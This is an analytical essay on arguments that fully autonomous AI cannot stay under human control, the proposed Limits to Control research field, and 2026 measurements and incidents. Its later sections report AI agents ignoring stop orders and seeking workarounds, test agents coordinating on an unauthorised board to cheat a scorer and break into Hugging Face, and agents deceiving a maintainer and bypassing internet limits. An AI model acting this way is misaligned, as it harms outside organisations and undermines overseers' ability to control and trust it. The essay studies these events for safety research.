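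However, control doesn't require long-range prediction. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't predict where it will be in a minute, but can keep it upright by responding to each small tilt. In the simplest linear case, a controller needs just over one bit of information per step to contain deviations that would otherwise double each step. A controller can also act on things it doesn't track. Boiling water kills bacteria even if no one knows which species are present. The untracked effects therefore support the conclusion only if some of them are harmful and can't be stopped by any such general measure.

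### Selection among machine parts

Selection needs parts that vary, differences that affect how often the parts survive or get copied, and copies that keep those differences. Ellen counts random copying errors as variation, but also the changes that occur when a system learns new code, assembles hardware differently, or connects existing parts in a way that can give them a new function. His example is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cats, which helps it reach its next host. He adds that machine variants needn't be parasites, since they could spread more easily by helping the rest of the machinery.

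For example, suppose one version of a maintenance program orders spare parts slightly earlier than another, so the machines running it last longer. If that version starts as one in a million copies and multiplies 1% faster per cycle than the other, it will make up half of all copies after about 1,400 cycles. That is nearly four years if a cycle takes a day, and over a century if it takes a month.

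But if a monitor removes 2% of the variant's copies in every cycle, the variant shrinks relative to the rest by about 1% per cycle and never spreads. Whether control can resist selection depends on these rates. Selection acts on more effects than a controller can measure, which Ellen presents as a "fundamental inequality" between the two, but that fact alone does not determine the outcome.

Ellen has a better argument that a fixed monitor is likely to get worse over time. The monitor removes only the variants it can detect, so the undetectable ones are left to spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. An improving monitor might keep up, but its own changes need checking too.

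He also argues that adding intelligence adds parts, and that the possible interactions between parts grow much faster than their number. If every part can affect every other, going from 1,000 parts to 2,000 raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about two million. But designers can limit which parts affect one another. If each part interacts with only ten others, doubling the number of parts just doubles the number of interacting pairs. Isolation is never perfect in a physical machine, so the strength of his argument depends on how much supposedly isolated parts still affect one another.

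### Different physical needs

People need air, water and temperatures close to room temperature at every stage of life. Making silicon chips involves heat and chemicals that would kill a person. Finished chips tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, and they don't need oxygen. Petillo considers this incompatibility uncontroversial.

Making chips requires conditions that people could not survive, such as the heat inside a furnace. Those conditions are needed only in certain places, so chip factories can and do operate in cities. The conclusion that the whole planet would become uninhabitable also requires assuming that the machinery keeps expanding and that nothing protects the land, air and water people use. That is plausible for machinery that grows without restraint, but it is an assumption about growth and doesn't follow from the chemistry alone.

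One proposal is to keep the machines apart from living things, perhaps on another planet. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises Landry's reply that the barrier would have to be perfect forever, because a single gap would let through machinery that could multiply until it had consumed all life. A barrier with a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year has a 99% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. However, a breach is final only if nobody can contain it. For example, infected animals occasionally enter rabies-free countries, and a quick response can keep the disease from spreading.

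Landry also argues that people would need something to offer the machines in exchange for maintaining the barrier. Ellen expects human labour to be worth almost nothing by then, since machines would do physical and intellectual work better.

Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Life took about 3.7 billion years to get from its origin to a species that is starting to cause a mass extinction. Ellen lists four reasons why machines would be so much faster:

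- They could put existing code to new uses instead of starting from nothing.
- Standard hardware lets them copy code quickly and exactly.
- They could make new hardware in days to months, while people take decades to grow up.
- Present conditions on Earth are further from what machines need than from what people need, so the machines would change them more.

These four reasons suggest that change would be fast, but they support an estimate of 50 or 5,000 years as well as one of 500. At one generation a month, machines would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years, compared with about 20 for people. Nobody can calculate how far machines would evolve in that time without knowing how much they vary, how strong selection is and how many variants a monitor removes.

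### What error correction can and can't do

Several critics reply that machines can copy information almost perfectly, which would leave almost no variation for selection to act on. In information theory, adding redundancy can make errors as rare as desired, as long as the transmission rate stays below a limit that depends on how noisy the channel is.

The simplest method is to store several copies of each bit and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others:

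| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | Less than 1 in 2 billion |

Every two extra copies make an error at least 25 times less likely. If a system added two copies per generation, its chances of failure across all generations would therefore have a finite sum, which lasting safety requires. So copying does not make drift inevitable. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some events can destroy every copy at once. Adding copies in the same building, for example, does not reduce the chance of losing them all in a fire.

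Ellen accepts that error correction works well for bits but doubts that it works for behaviour. A perfect copy of a harmful program is still harmful. Correcting errors requires a standard for what counts as an error, and that standard is harder to define for a neural network's behaviour than for bits, and harder still for its effects on the world. Error correction also works by preventing change, but a learning system has to change. It must accept useful lessons and reject harmful ones, which a code that protects bits can't distinguish.

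He also thinks monitoring has practical limits. It takes many pieces of code to work out the effects of one piece, and the monitoring code has effects of its own. By the time a monitor finds a fault, the consequences may have spread beyond its reach. The undetectable backdoors described earlier give this some support, though someone plants them on purpose.

A defender of the argument, commenting on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, cites the Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight even though Boeing and its regulator had procedures to prevent this. Small lapses had combined in a way nobody had planned for. The case shows that control procedures sometimes fail. Flying has still become much safer over the decades as investigators learned from accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident in which an AI caused human extinction.

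### An AI that suppresses its own evolution

Some people in the forum discussions reply that an aligned AI powerful enough to have no rivals could prevent harmful selection. It could design a successor with extremely strong error correction and keep any part from multiplying on its own. It would also be under no pressure to expand, because it would have no competitors.

Ellen answers that this assumes the AI can control all its own effects, which is the point in dispute. Even a single AI would consist of many parts, which could compete as cancer cells do within one body. Another commenter points out that uncontrolled cancer kills only the person who has it, but a single dominant AI has no other individuals to carry on.

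The comparison with cancer also partly supports the critics. Elephants have far more cells than people, yet cancer kills a smaller share of them, so defences against cancer can keep up with body size. Ellen would reply that elephants with better defences left more offspring, whereas safeguards that protect people would burden machines that don't need people, so selection would tend to remove them. This is a good reason not to expect such safeguards to evolve by themselves, but the argument is weaker if an AI deliberately maintains them.

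A reader of Petillo's post suggests 100 layers of defence, each replaced as soon as the others detect a fault in it. If every layer independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all 100 failing together would be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Real layers share faults, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, so the real chance would be far higher. Ellen objects that redundancy works in aircraft because their software isn't constantly changing. A designer could keep the defences fixed while the rest of the system learns, but fixed defences may miss new kinds of fault.

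Another suggestion is that an AI that cared about people and foresaw its own drift would refuse to become self-sufficient. It could, for instance, leave people in control of the chip factories so that it would always depend on them. Petillo replies that somebody else would then build an AI without this restriction, and that the careful AI would need a dangerous amount of power to stop them. He may well be right, but in saying so he concedes that an AI could avoid the problem by not making its own parts. The difficulty is then competition between developers, which laws and treaties might address, rather than a limit set by physics.

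### Plausible or inevitable

One LessWrong commenter finds the scenario plausible but not logically necessary. The commenter points out that Hindus in India have held cows sacred for thousands of years, although they could have eaten them, and asks why a machine civilisation couldn't have a lasting taboo against harming living things. The commenter also notes that machines could expand elsewhere in the solar system.

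Ellen replies that cows and people share the same basic biology and need similar conditions, so people give up relatively little by protecting cows. He also considers a few thousand years a short time in human evolution. About 160 human generations have passed since Hinduism began, while machines that reproduced monthly would go through as many in 13 years. He argues that some machines would stay on Earth, because a population doesn't decide anything together, and that restraint would have to be almost universal to protect people.

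Ellen and Landry claim that restraint always fails. The cows don't show that it can last through thousands of generations of machines, but a single possible world in which it lasted would refute the claim that failure is logically necessary. A simple model in which a monitor removes variants faster than they multiply describes such a world. The claim therefore has to depend on facts about real machines. Ellen answers that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is fair, but the argument then requires evidence about how likely failure is and how soon it would happen.

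Another commenter suspects that the argument depends on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo says it doesn't. The timescale still matters, because people might reasonably accept the risk if selection took a million years to overcome the safeguards. Someone else in the discussions suggests studying how long that could be delayed.

Another objection is that humanity is also a learning system that never stops changing, and nobody has perpetual control over it. If limited control over such a system always ended in disaster, people would be doomed with or without AI. Petillo agrees that people could destroy the living world, but says they have a reason to hold back that self-sufficient machines would lack, because people depend on it for food and air. People have driven many species to extinction when they had little use for them, which suggests that this difference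 matters. But they have also spent heavily to save giant pandas, which people don't need for their own survival, so dependence isn't the only thing that can hold a powerful species back.

### What Landry and Ellen still have to show

The five steps have very different levels of support:

| Step | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts need replacing | Hardware wears out | A reason why people couldn't keep making the parts |
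| Control loops miss most effects | Sensors, models and actuators all have limits | Evidence that the missed effects include harmful ones nobody can stop |
| Selection favours parts that persist | Well-established biology | Rates of variation and selection for machines |
| Control can't hold selection back | An informal comparison of how many effects each acts on | A formal statement, a published proof or measurements |
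| Machines need lethal conditions | How factories make chips today | Evidence that the conditions must spread beyond the factories |

Petillo and several readers agree that the claim about control is the crux. When a reader asked for the proof, Ellen didn't give one, replying that readers might not recognise a proof in an unfamiliar formal language and first needed to understand the premises. According to Petillo, the claim that an AI's complexity grows faster than its capacity for control depends on mathematics he doesn't understand well enough to present. Ellen reports that a reader of one of his exchanges thought he had asserted the claim more than proved it.

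As Ellen says, unfamiliar proofs can take years to gain acceptance, but others can't check a proof until they see it. He and Landry have argued their case mainly in forum posts, podcasts and essays on Landry's website, which aren't peer reviewed. The research field they propose would give others a way to examine their argument.

Researchers could test part of the claim by simulating a growing population of programs that copy and modify themselves. They could add a monitor with limited capacity and measure whether the share of harmful variants it misses rises or falls as the population grows. The simulation could show the conditions under which a monitor keeps up, but it wouldn't settle what happens on a whole planet.

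## The proposed research field on the limits of control

A simulation like this would be one small project in Limits to Control, a research field that Ellen and others are trying to establish. They want to find out which effects of a fully autonomous AI would be impossible to control by any method.

### From a call for help to a workshop

Yampolskiy had collected dozens of impossibility results from other fields, but said in 2022 that he had no time to examine most of them. He asked for help in a note that von Wendt and Ellen published with their summary of his article. He wanted two or three independent scholars to each take one result, explain why it matters for AI safety and work out how it applies to AI. He offered to comment on their drafts, and asked funders to buy out his teaching hours and pay stipends to newcomers.

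Ellen first named the field in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, which also gave it three tasks and a set of definitions. He later renamed the field Limits to Control and revised the definitions, most recently in July 2025.

The month before, researchers interested in the field met for three days at the University of Louisville. *Limits to Control Workshop*, the announcement by the host, the Canadian non-profit Horizon Omega, lists Yampolskiy, Landry and Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks to humanity, among the guests. Most participants had to pay for their own travel, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered a grant. The programme included a session by Thibaud Veron on toy models of control and a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

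Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review* confirms that the workshop took place from 11 to 13 June and mentions one product, a public statement in which the participants argued that reliable control eventually becomes impossible in principle as AI systems approach full autonomy. They also called for urgent work to map the unknown thresholds at which this happens. The announcement had described the idea that people can keep enough control as a hypothesis to investigate. Three days of discussion can't have settled whether they can, and Horizon Omega doesn't report a new proof.

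The announcement's reading list also included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron. As of October 2026 there is no sign that it has been published, though it may have appeared under a title that hides the connection. The field remains tiny. Volunteers ran Horizon Omega in 2025, and its plans for 2026 don't list a second workshop.

### Limits, dynamics and theorems

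*Limits to Control* sets three tasks:

1. Find fundamental limits to controlling fully autonomous AI by any method.
2. Find dynamics, meaning ways in which such an AI keeps changing its surroundings, that nobody can control sufficiently because of those limits.
3. Prove that long-term safety is impossible, by showing that it contradicts the outcome of those dynamics.

A fundamental limit has to come from physics or from how information moves through the system. A lack of money or skill doesn't count.

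Rabbits on an island show how the tasks fit together. Suppose the number of rabbits, x, grows by a tenth each month, a warden can catch at most five a month, and more than 100 rabbits would ruin the crops. If the warden always catches five, then

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 5

Subtracting 50 from both sides gives

x(t+1) − 50 = 1.1(x(t) − 50)

So a population above 50 grows every month. If the island starts with 60 rabbits, it has more than 100 after 17 months. The limit is the warden's maximum catch, the dynamic is the growth from above 50, and the theorem is that no catching plan can protect the crops forever if the island starts with more than 50 rabbits.

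The theorem is true, but a second warden would double the maximum catch to ten and keep the crops safe from any starting number up to 100. The limit therefore came only from a shortage of wardens. Ellen and Landry need a limit that a better monitor could not raise.

### What the definitions let the field conclude

Ellen's revisions changed what a theorem would have to show:

| Term | *Fundamental Controllability Limits* | *Limits to Control* |
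|---|---|---|
| The system | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can modify itself | Fully autonomous AI that needs no people or other organic life |
| Long term, in theory | For ever | For ever |
| Long term, in practice | Over a thousand years | Hundreds of years |
| The dynamics | Impossible to control | Impossible to control sufficiently |

The older definition of AGI included the claim that nobody can decide whether its builders alone determined its aims. That put part of the conclusion into the definition, so Ellen was right to drop it. Asking about sufficient control is also an improvement, because hardly anyone claims full control is possible.

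In both versions, an AI is safe if its operations keep the surrounding conditions within the range that people need to survive. This is a very low standard, which would make an impossibility theorem powerful, because an AI that can't leave people with breathable air can't be safe in any fuller sense. But a proof that an AI meets this standard would offer little comfort, since the AI could meet it while imprisoning everyone. The workshop participants also worried about people losing their self-determination, which the definition leaves out.

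The shorter period makes a theorem harder to prove but more useful. If Landry is right that self-sufficient machines would cause extinction in less than 500 years, nobody could promise a thousand years of safety, but someone could still promise 300 unless Landry shows that extinction would come sooner.

A superintelligence that ran on chips made by people wouldn't be fully autonomous in Ellen's sense. A theorem about fully autonomous AI could therefore justify a ban on machinery that maintains itself, but it wouldn't show that people must lose control of anything less independent. The definition also treats maintaining and adapting physical parts as a consequence of persistent learning, but a chess program can learn for years on the same computer. A factory that repaired itself but never learned would fall outside the definition, so such a theorem wouldn't rule it out.

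Ellen's definition of control is the most questionable one. It requires tracking an AI's effects before correcting them. Under this definition, a proof that nobody can track all the harmful effects would show that nobody can control them all. But the field's first task refers to control by any method, so a theorem would also have to cover measures that work without tracking, like the lever that resets the dial.

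### Von Wendt's red lines

In a related proposal in 2022, Karl von Wendt suggested that researchers study "uncontrollable AI" instead of AGI or superintelligence, because those terms are vague and make people think of science fiction. He calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around or counter nearly all the measures people take to correct its decisions or restrict its influence.

Von Wendt describes this as a "game of dominance". The AI tries to bring about one state of the world, people want another and try to stop it, and the AI wins if it succeeds anyway. It may not have to be more intelligent than people in every way. An AI that was extremely good at manipulating people might win even if it couldn't tie a shoelace. But he thinks it would need "strategic awareness", Joseph Carlsmith's term for recognising that it is part of its own plan. An AI without this would have no reason to stop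 people from switching it off.

Von Wendt wants researchers to find out which abilities would be enough for an AI to overcome human control, so that people can draw red lines and develop advanced AI safely without crossing them. He doesn't claim to know the answer himself. For example, researchers could put AI agents in a simulated company, vary their skill at persuasion, hacking and planning, and measure how often the staff fail to stop them. They would need to test skills in combination, because two skills that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. With ten skills that an agent either has or lacks, there are 1,024 combinations.

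Campaigners and scientists have proposed red lines without waiting for such research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, reports that scientists who met in Beijing proposed red lines against autonomous replication, power-seeking and deception. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes designs that let an AI copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, and calls for independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that isn't obviously controllable. Global Call for AI Red Lines, in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), urges governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has shown that they are the right limits. For example, an AI that can't copy itself might still persuade someone to copy it.

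Von Wendt's question is easier to study than Ellen's because it concerns a contest between people and one AI that can be over in a day. Ellen also counts an AI's control over its own parts as control, and asks whether such control could last for centuries. Researchers in AI control, an engineering field described in *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), develop safeguards against AI systems that may try to undermine those safeguards. The question in Limits to Control is whether any safeguard could keep working on a fully autonomous AI.

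### A research question for each task

A search for fundamental limits could begin with Ellen's claim that an AI's complexity grows faster than anyone's capacity to control it. The data-rate theorem suggests a way to test whether, as a learning system gets larger, the information needed to control it grows faster than the information a controller can handle. Suppose one part in ten has a deviation that grows by 10% per step unless corrected. Controlling each deviation takes about 0.14 bits per step, so a system with 1,000 parts needs about 14 bits per step and one with 2,000 needs about 28. If one *pair* of parts in ten has such a deviation instead, the two systems need about 6,900 and 27,500 bits per step. A monitor whose capacity doubles whenever the system doubles in size would keep up in the first case but eventually fall behind in the second.

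Researchers could measure which pattern real learning systems follow. The result would be negative if they found a way to build useful systems of any size whose need for information never exceeded the monitor's capacity.

Researchers can start by measuring how well users can control existing models, although these measurements can't settle the question. *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple's machine learning researchers, treats a conversation with a generative model as a control process. It estimates which outputs a user can bring about and bounds the error of that estimate. In its experiments, controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the set-up. Even if a user can't get some output by writing prompts, a different method might still work.

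Researchers searching for dynamics could ask whether delegating decisions to AI makes it harder for people to take those decisions back. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes how the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled the gradual loss of human agency, the capacity to set and pursue one's own goals. Boudreaux expects the loss to feel like a convenience until AI has shaped all the options people see.

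Hospitals could test a small part of this. Doctors who had used an AI to make diagnoses for one, three or ten years could work on practice cases without it, while researchers measured how long they took to get back to their old standard. If the ten-year group recovered as fast as the others, the result would be negative. If they took much longer, or never recovered, that would be evidence of a threshold. Such a threshold still wouldn't be the kind of dynamic Ellen's field is meant to find, because people can survive without agency. Simulated populations of self-copying programs are closer to his definition, and the result there would be negative if a monitor kept up as the population grew.

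A theorem needs a more exact question. For example, is there a set of plausible assumptions under which every possible monitor has at least a 99% chance of failing within 300 years? Researchers could write the assumptions and proof for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, so that readers wouldn't have to check the reasoning themselves. A negative result would be a counterexample, a model that meets all the assumptions but in which some monitor has less than a 99% chance of failing in that time. Failing to find a proof wouldn't count as a negative result, since the proof might just be difficult. Even with a perfect proof, researchers would have to show that real machines meet the assumptions.

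### The case for funding it

The best argument for funding this research is that it costs little and might reveal a mistaken assumption before anyone builds highly capable machines. According to an essay on Philosophy News, researchers publish hundreds of papers on AI safety and security every year, all of which assume that people can control such machines.

Suppose a project costs a million dollars and has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping people from building something that would do ten billion dollars of damage. The expected benefit is ten million dollars, or ten times the cost. These numbers are invented, and the benefit would be zero if no result, even a valid theorem, would change what developers do.

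Some policy proposals already depend on whether advanced AI can be controlled. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents an initiative to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Someone would then have to judge whether a design meets that condition, or whether any design could. According to 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, Anthropic has suggested that companies consider slowing or pausing frontier development so that researchers can study the harms of self-improving AI. Researchers would use that time better if they already knew which questions about control to answer.

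It is less clear what people should do if the result is positive. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* says that if advanced AI really is uncontrollable, safety measures based on control are ultimately futile and only alignment is left. The workshop's organisers reject alignment as an alternative because they think it also relies on control mechanisms. In their view, the remaining option would be not to build fully autonomous AI.

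The research could be useful even if people can control AI. In UofL News' *Heading off catastrophe*, Yampolskiy says he wants to understand how many of the tools for controlling AI are available even in theory. Engineers could then avoid wasting time on the others. In UofL News' *Q&A*, he says the best case is that he is wrong and control is possible.

### Objections to funding it

The field seems to start from the conclusion that advanced AI cannot be controlled. It includes a task for proving that safety is impossible but none for proving that it is possible. Yampolskiy writes that nobody knows whether the control problem is solvable, yet the workshop participants announced that reliable control eventually fails. Before the workshop, someone asked whether it would cover AI that wants people to control it. An organiser replied that this might come up in discussion, but that the planned talks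 were more about an AI's surroundings. The programme therefore gave little room to one of the main ways control could turn out to be possible. A commenter on *The Control Problem* thinks that claiming to have proved the problem unsolvable makes the work less valuable, because it distracts from a good idea about how machines' physical needs shape their behaviour in the long run.

Researchers can study limits more evenly by trying to prove what is possible as well as what is impossible. In 1948 Claude Shannon did both for communication through a noisy channel. He proved that no code is reliable above a certain rate and that reliable codes exist for every rate below it. Engineers learned from this which attempts were hopeless and which were worth continuing. A funder of research on control could likewise pay for both kinds of proof.

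Sandberg's question, whether we learn anything from theoretical limits, is harder to answer. We clearly learn very little from some of them. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a paper in which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer can't perform more than about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That limit is fundamental, but an AI chip performs around 10¹⁵, so the limit doesn't affect chip design. The data-rate theorem is more useful because engineers can calculate the limit for a particular system and compare it with the equipment they have. A theorem about AI would need to provide a number of this kind to be of much use.

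Practical limits may also matter sooner than fundamental ones. An opinion piece in The Hill asks whether people can solve the control problem accurately enough and in time, and how much energy and computing power that would take. A method that works in principle doesn't help if it arrives too late. Ellen's definition of a fundamental limit excludes such practical obstacles, though they could lead to the same disaster.

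Another objection is that control doesn't have to last for centuries, because people might only need to control AI for long enough to get its help with the next stage of the problem. Ellen replies that he is talking about how control works in general, so any limits would apply to the later stages too. That is true, but people could be in a much better position to deal with those limits by then.

*Beyond Control* objects to the emphasis on machines getting out of control. It argues that AI remains under control, and that the danger comes from those who control it, whose motives may not match the public interest. This describes AI that companies own and maintain well, but it doesn't answer Ellen's question about machinery that no longer needs a company.

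The main arguments are also hard to check. In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen mentions that he has tried more than ten times to summarise Landry's arguments. Readers may still be confused because the ideas are unfamiliar or because the reasoning has a gap, and another summary won't show which. A funder could pay a logician with no stake in the answer to spend a year writing out the premises and either completing the proof or identifying the step that fails. This would cost about one salary and would be worth doing before funding research that assumes the conclusion.

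## Measuring controllability and preventing loss of control in existing systems

Even without a finished theory of control, researchers can find out whether people can stop today's AI agents. They can give agents orders and count how often the agents comply. They can also study cases in which agents did things nobody had authorised, several of which have occurred in 2026.

### Orders that agents ignore

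Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, define controllability as how reliably people can interrupt, override, redirect and constrain an AI system while it runs, without making it less useful the rest of the time. They argue that alignment training doesn't provide this. Training changes what a model usually does, but people also need to be able to step in when it does something else.

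The benchmark ControlBench has 900 tasks for AI agents. Each task combines a goal with a control condition, such as a stop signal or a ban, and specifies what the agent must not do and how to judge whether it did. For example, an agent might have to find out why a server is slow without opening any file that contains passwords. It fails if it makes real progress towards opening one. The tasks fall into six categories of 150 each, all about computer security, such as maintaining unauthorised access to a system or gathering information about its internal workings.

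Li and colleagues tested agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a language model use files, a command line and the web. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One version had no added safeguards, one had published safety instructions (SafeSkills), and one had software that selected such instructions automatically (AutoSkills). The failure rates were:

| Tasks | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
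|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering internal information | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to get the same forbidden result. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat control signals as preferences expressed in conversation, when they should treat them as binding.

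The safeguards made little difference, and perhaps none. If the three sets of runs count as independent samples, two equally controllable agents would differ by 4.5 percentage points or more about one time in 20. The agent without safeguards also had more time per session (15 minutes rather than ten) and more retries (up to eight rather than five), which could explain part of the gap.

The 63% failure rate also doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues generated the tasks with techniques for tricking models and kept those that posed a serious conflict. They tested only one underlying model, and they acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out robots, finance and critical infrastructure. The failure rate also doesn't measure usefulness, which is part of their definition, so an agent that refused every task would have a failure rate of zero.

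The biggest limitation of ControlBench is that its orders were text in the agent's instructions. Each agent ran in an isolated container, and its session ended after a fixed time whether or not it had obeyed. The person running the container can therefore still stop an agent that fails every task. The benchmark measures whether agents obey orders, and obedience matters most when nobody can switch the agents off in time.

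Li and colleagues propose a control layer that every agent action has to pass through and that can block, pause or end a run. Stopping an agent would then depend less on its cooperation. They haven't built the full system, and it would work only if agents couldn't bypass the layer.

### Three grades of loss of control

An agent that ignores an order in a sealed container does no harm, so a failure rate doesn't show how serious a failure would be elsewhere. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. According to Apollo Research, which published the playbook, they reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They placed these on the two scales, using economic impact as a rough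 substitute for both, and arrived at three grades:

| Grade | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe possible, such as human extinction | No |

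Stix and colleagues say that the boundaries between the grades aren't exact. Chin and colleagues point out that the playbook never defines control, so the grades mostly measure consequences. An agent that ignores every order but only wastes electricity would count as a deviation, while a brief fault in a well-supervised power grid could be a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues also exclude the gradual loss of human power to AI from the grades because it is so uncertain.

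For prevention, they concentrate on what people can decide from outside, because researchers don't yet know well enough which abilities and tendencies lead a model to escape control. Take an agent that orders supplies for a hospital:

- The *deployment context* is the hospital and the job. People should ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether an error could spread to other systems.
- *Affordances* are what the agent has available to act with, such as an email account. People should remove any that the job doesn't need.
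- *Permissions* are what it may do with them. The hospital might let it spend up to £500 without approval.

These measures work even if nobody understands the model, which makes them practical now. But Stix and colleagues also recommend considering every action an affordance could enable, and it may be impossible to list all of those actions for a capable agent.

Apollo Research expects economic and strategic pressure to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has so much access and ability that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Solving alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because well-aligned systems can still have ordinary faults. Apollo compares each later change in the system or its use to another roll of the dice, and risk can accumulate in a similar way over many versions of an AI. It recommends avoiding or delaying this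 state or, failing that, relying on testing, monitoring and emergency plans for as long as it lasts. The first recommendation is better, because if one malfunction is enough to cause a disaster, the safeguards are already too weak.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat.

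Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

People were slow to notice. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and unauthorized internet access in late May. On 5 July a security team began dealing with an outage the agents had caused, but its leaders didn't know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

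The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

Once OpenAI learned of the attack, it stopped the tests and quarantined the internal model responsible for most of it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Based on the damage disclosed so far, the attack was a deviation, though that term understates the seriousness of 700 agents breaking into another company.

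OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack, so this doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a different kind of attack.

OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. If the same reduction had applied to joining the attack, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700. Seven agents could still do damage, and a single agent started the message board.

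A more basic cause was that many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is now training agents to report a broken task or stop safely. This could be more effective than adding another barrier, because an agent that stops has less reason to look for a way out.

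The independent investigators couldn't check most of OpenAI's explanations. They spent six days at the company and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the safeguards and planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause.

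### Other incidents in 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

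About one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

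The activity began on 25 July. A general security alert drew attention to it on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from it, so this was also a deviation. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might have fooled the maintainer.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems in tests before release. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Judging by the damage disclosed, these breaches also look like deviations.

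OpenAI had another lapse on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covered OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision isn't a loss of control of any grade, because people found a problem and kept the model from the public. But withholding a model doesn't make it safe to run inside the company. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most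 of the Hugging Face attack.

### Where the control loop broke

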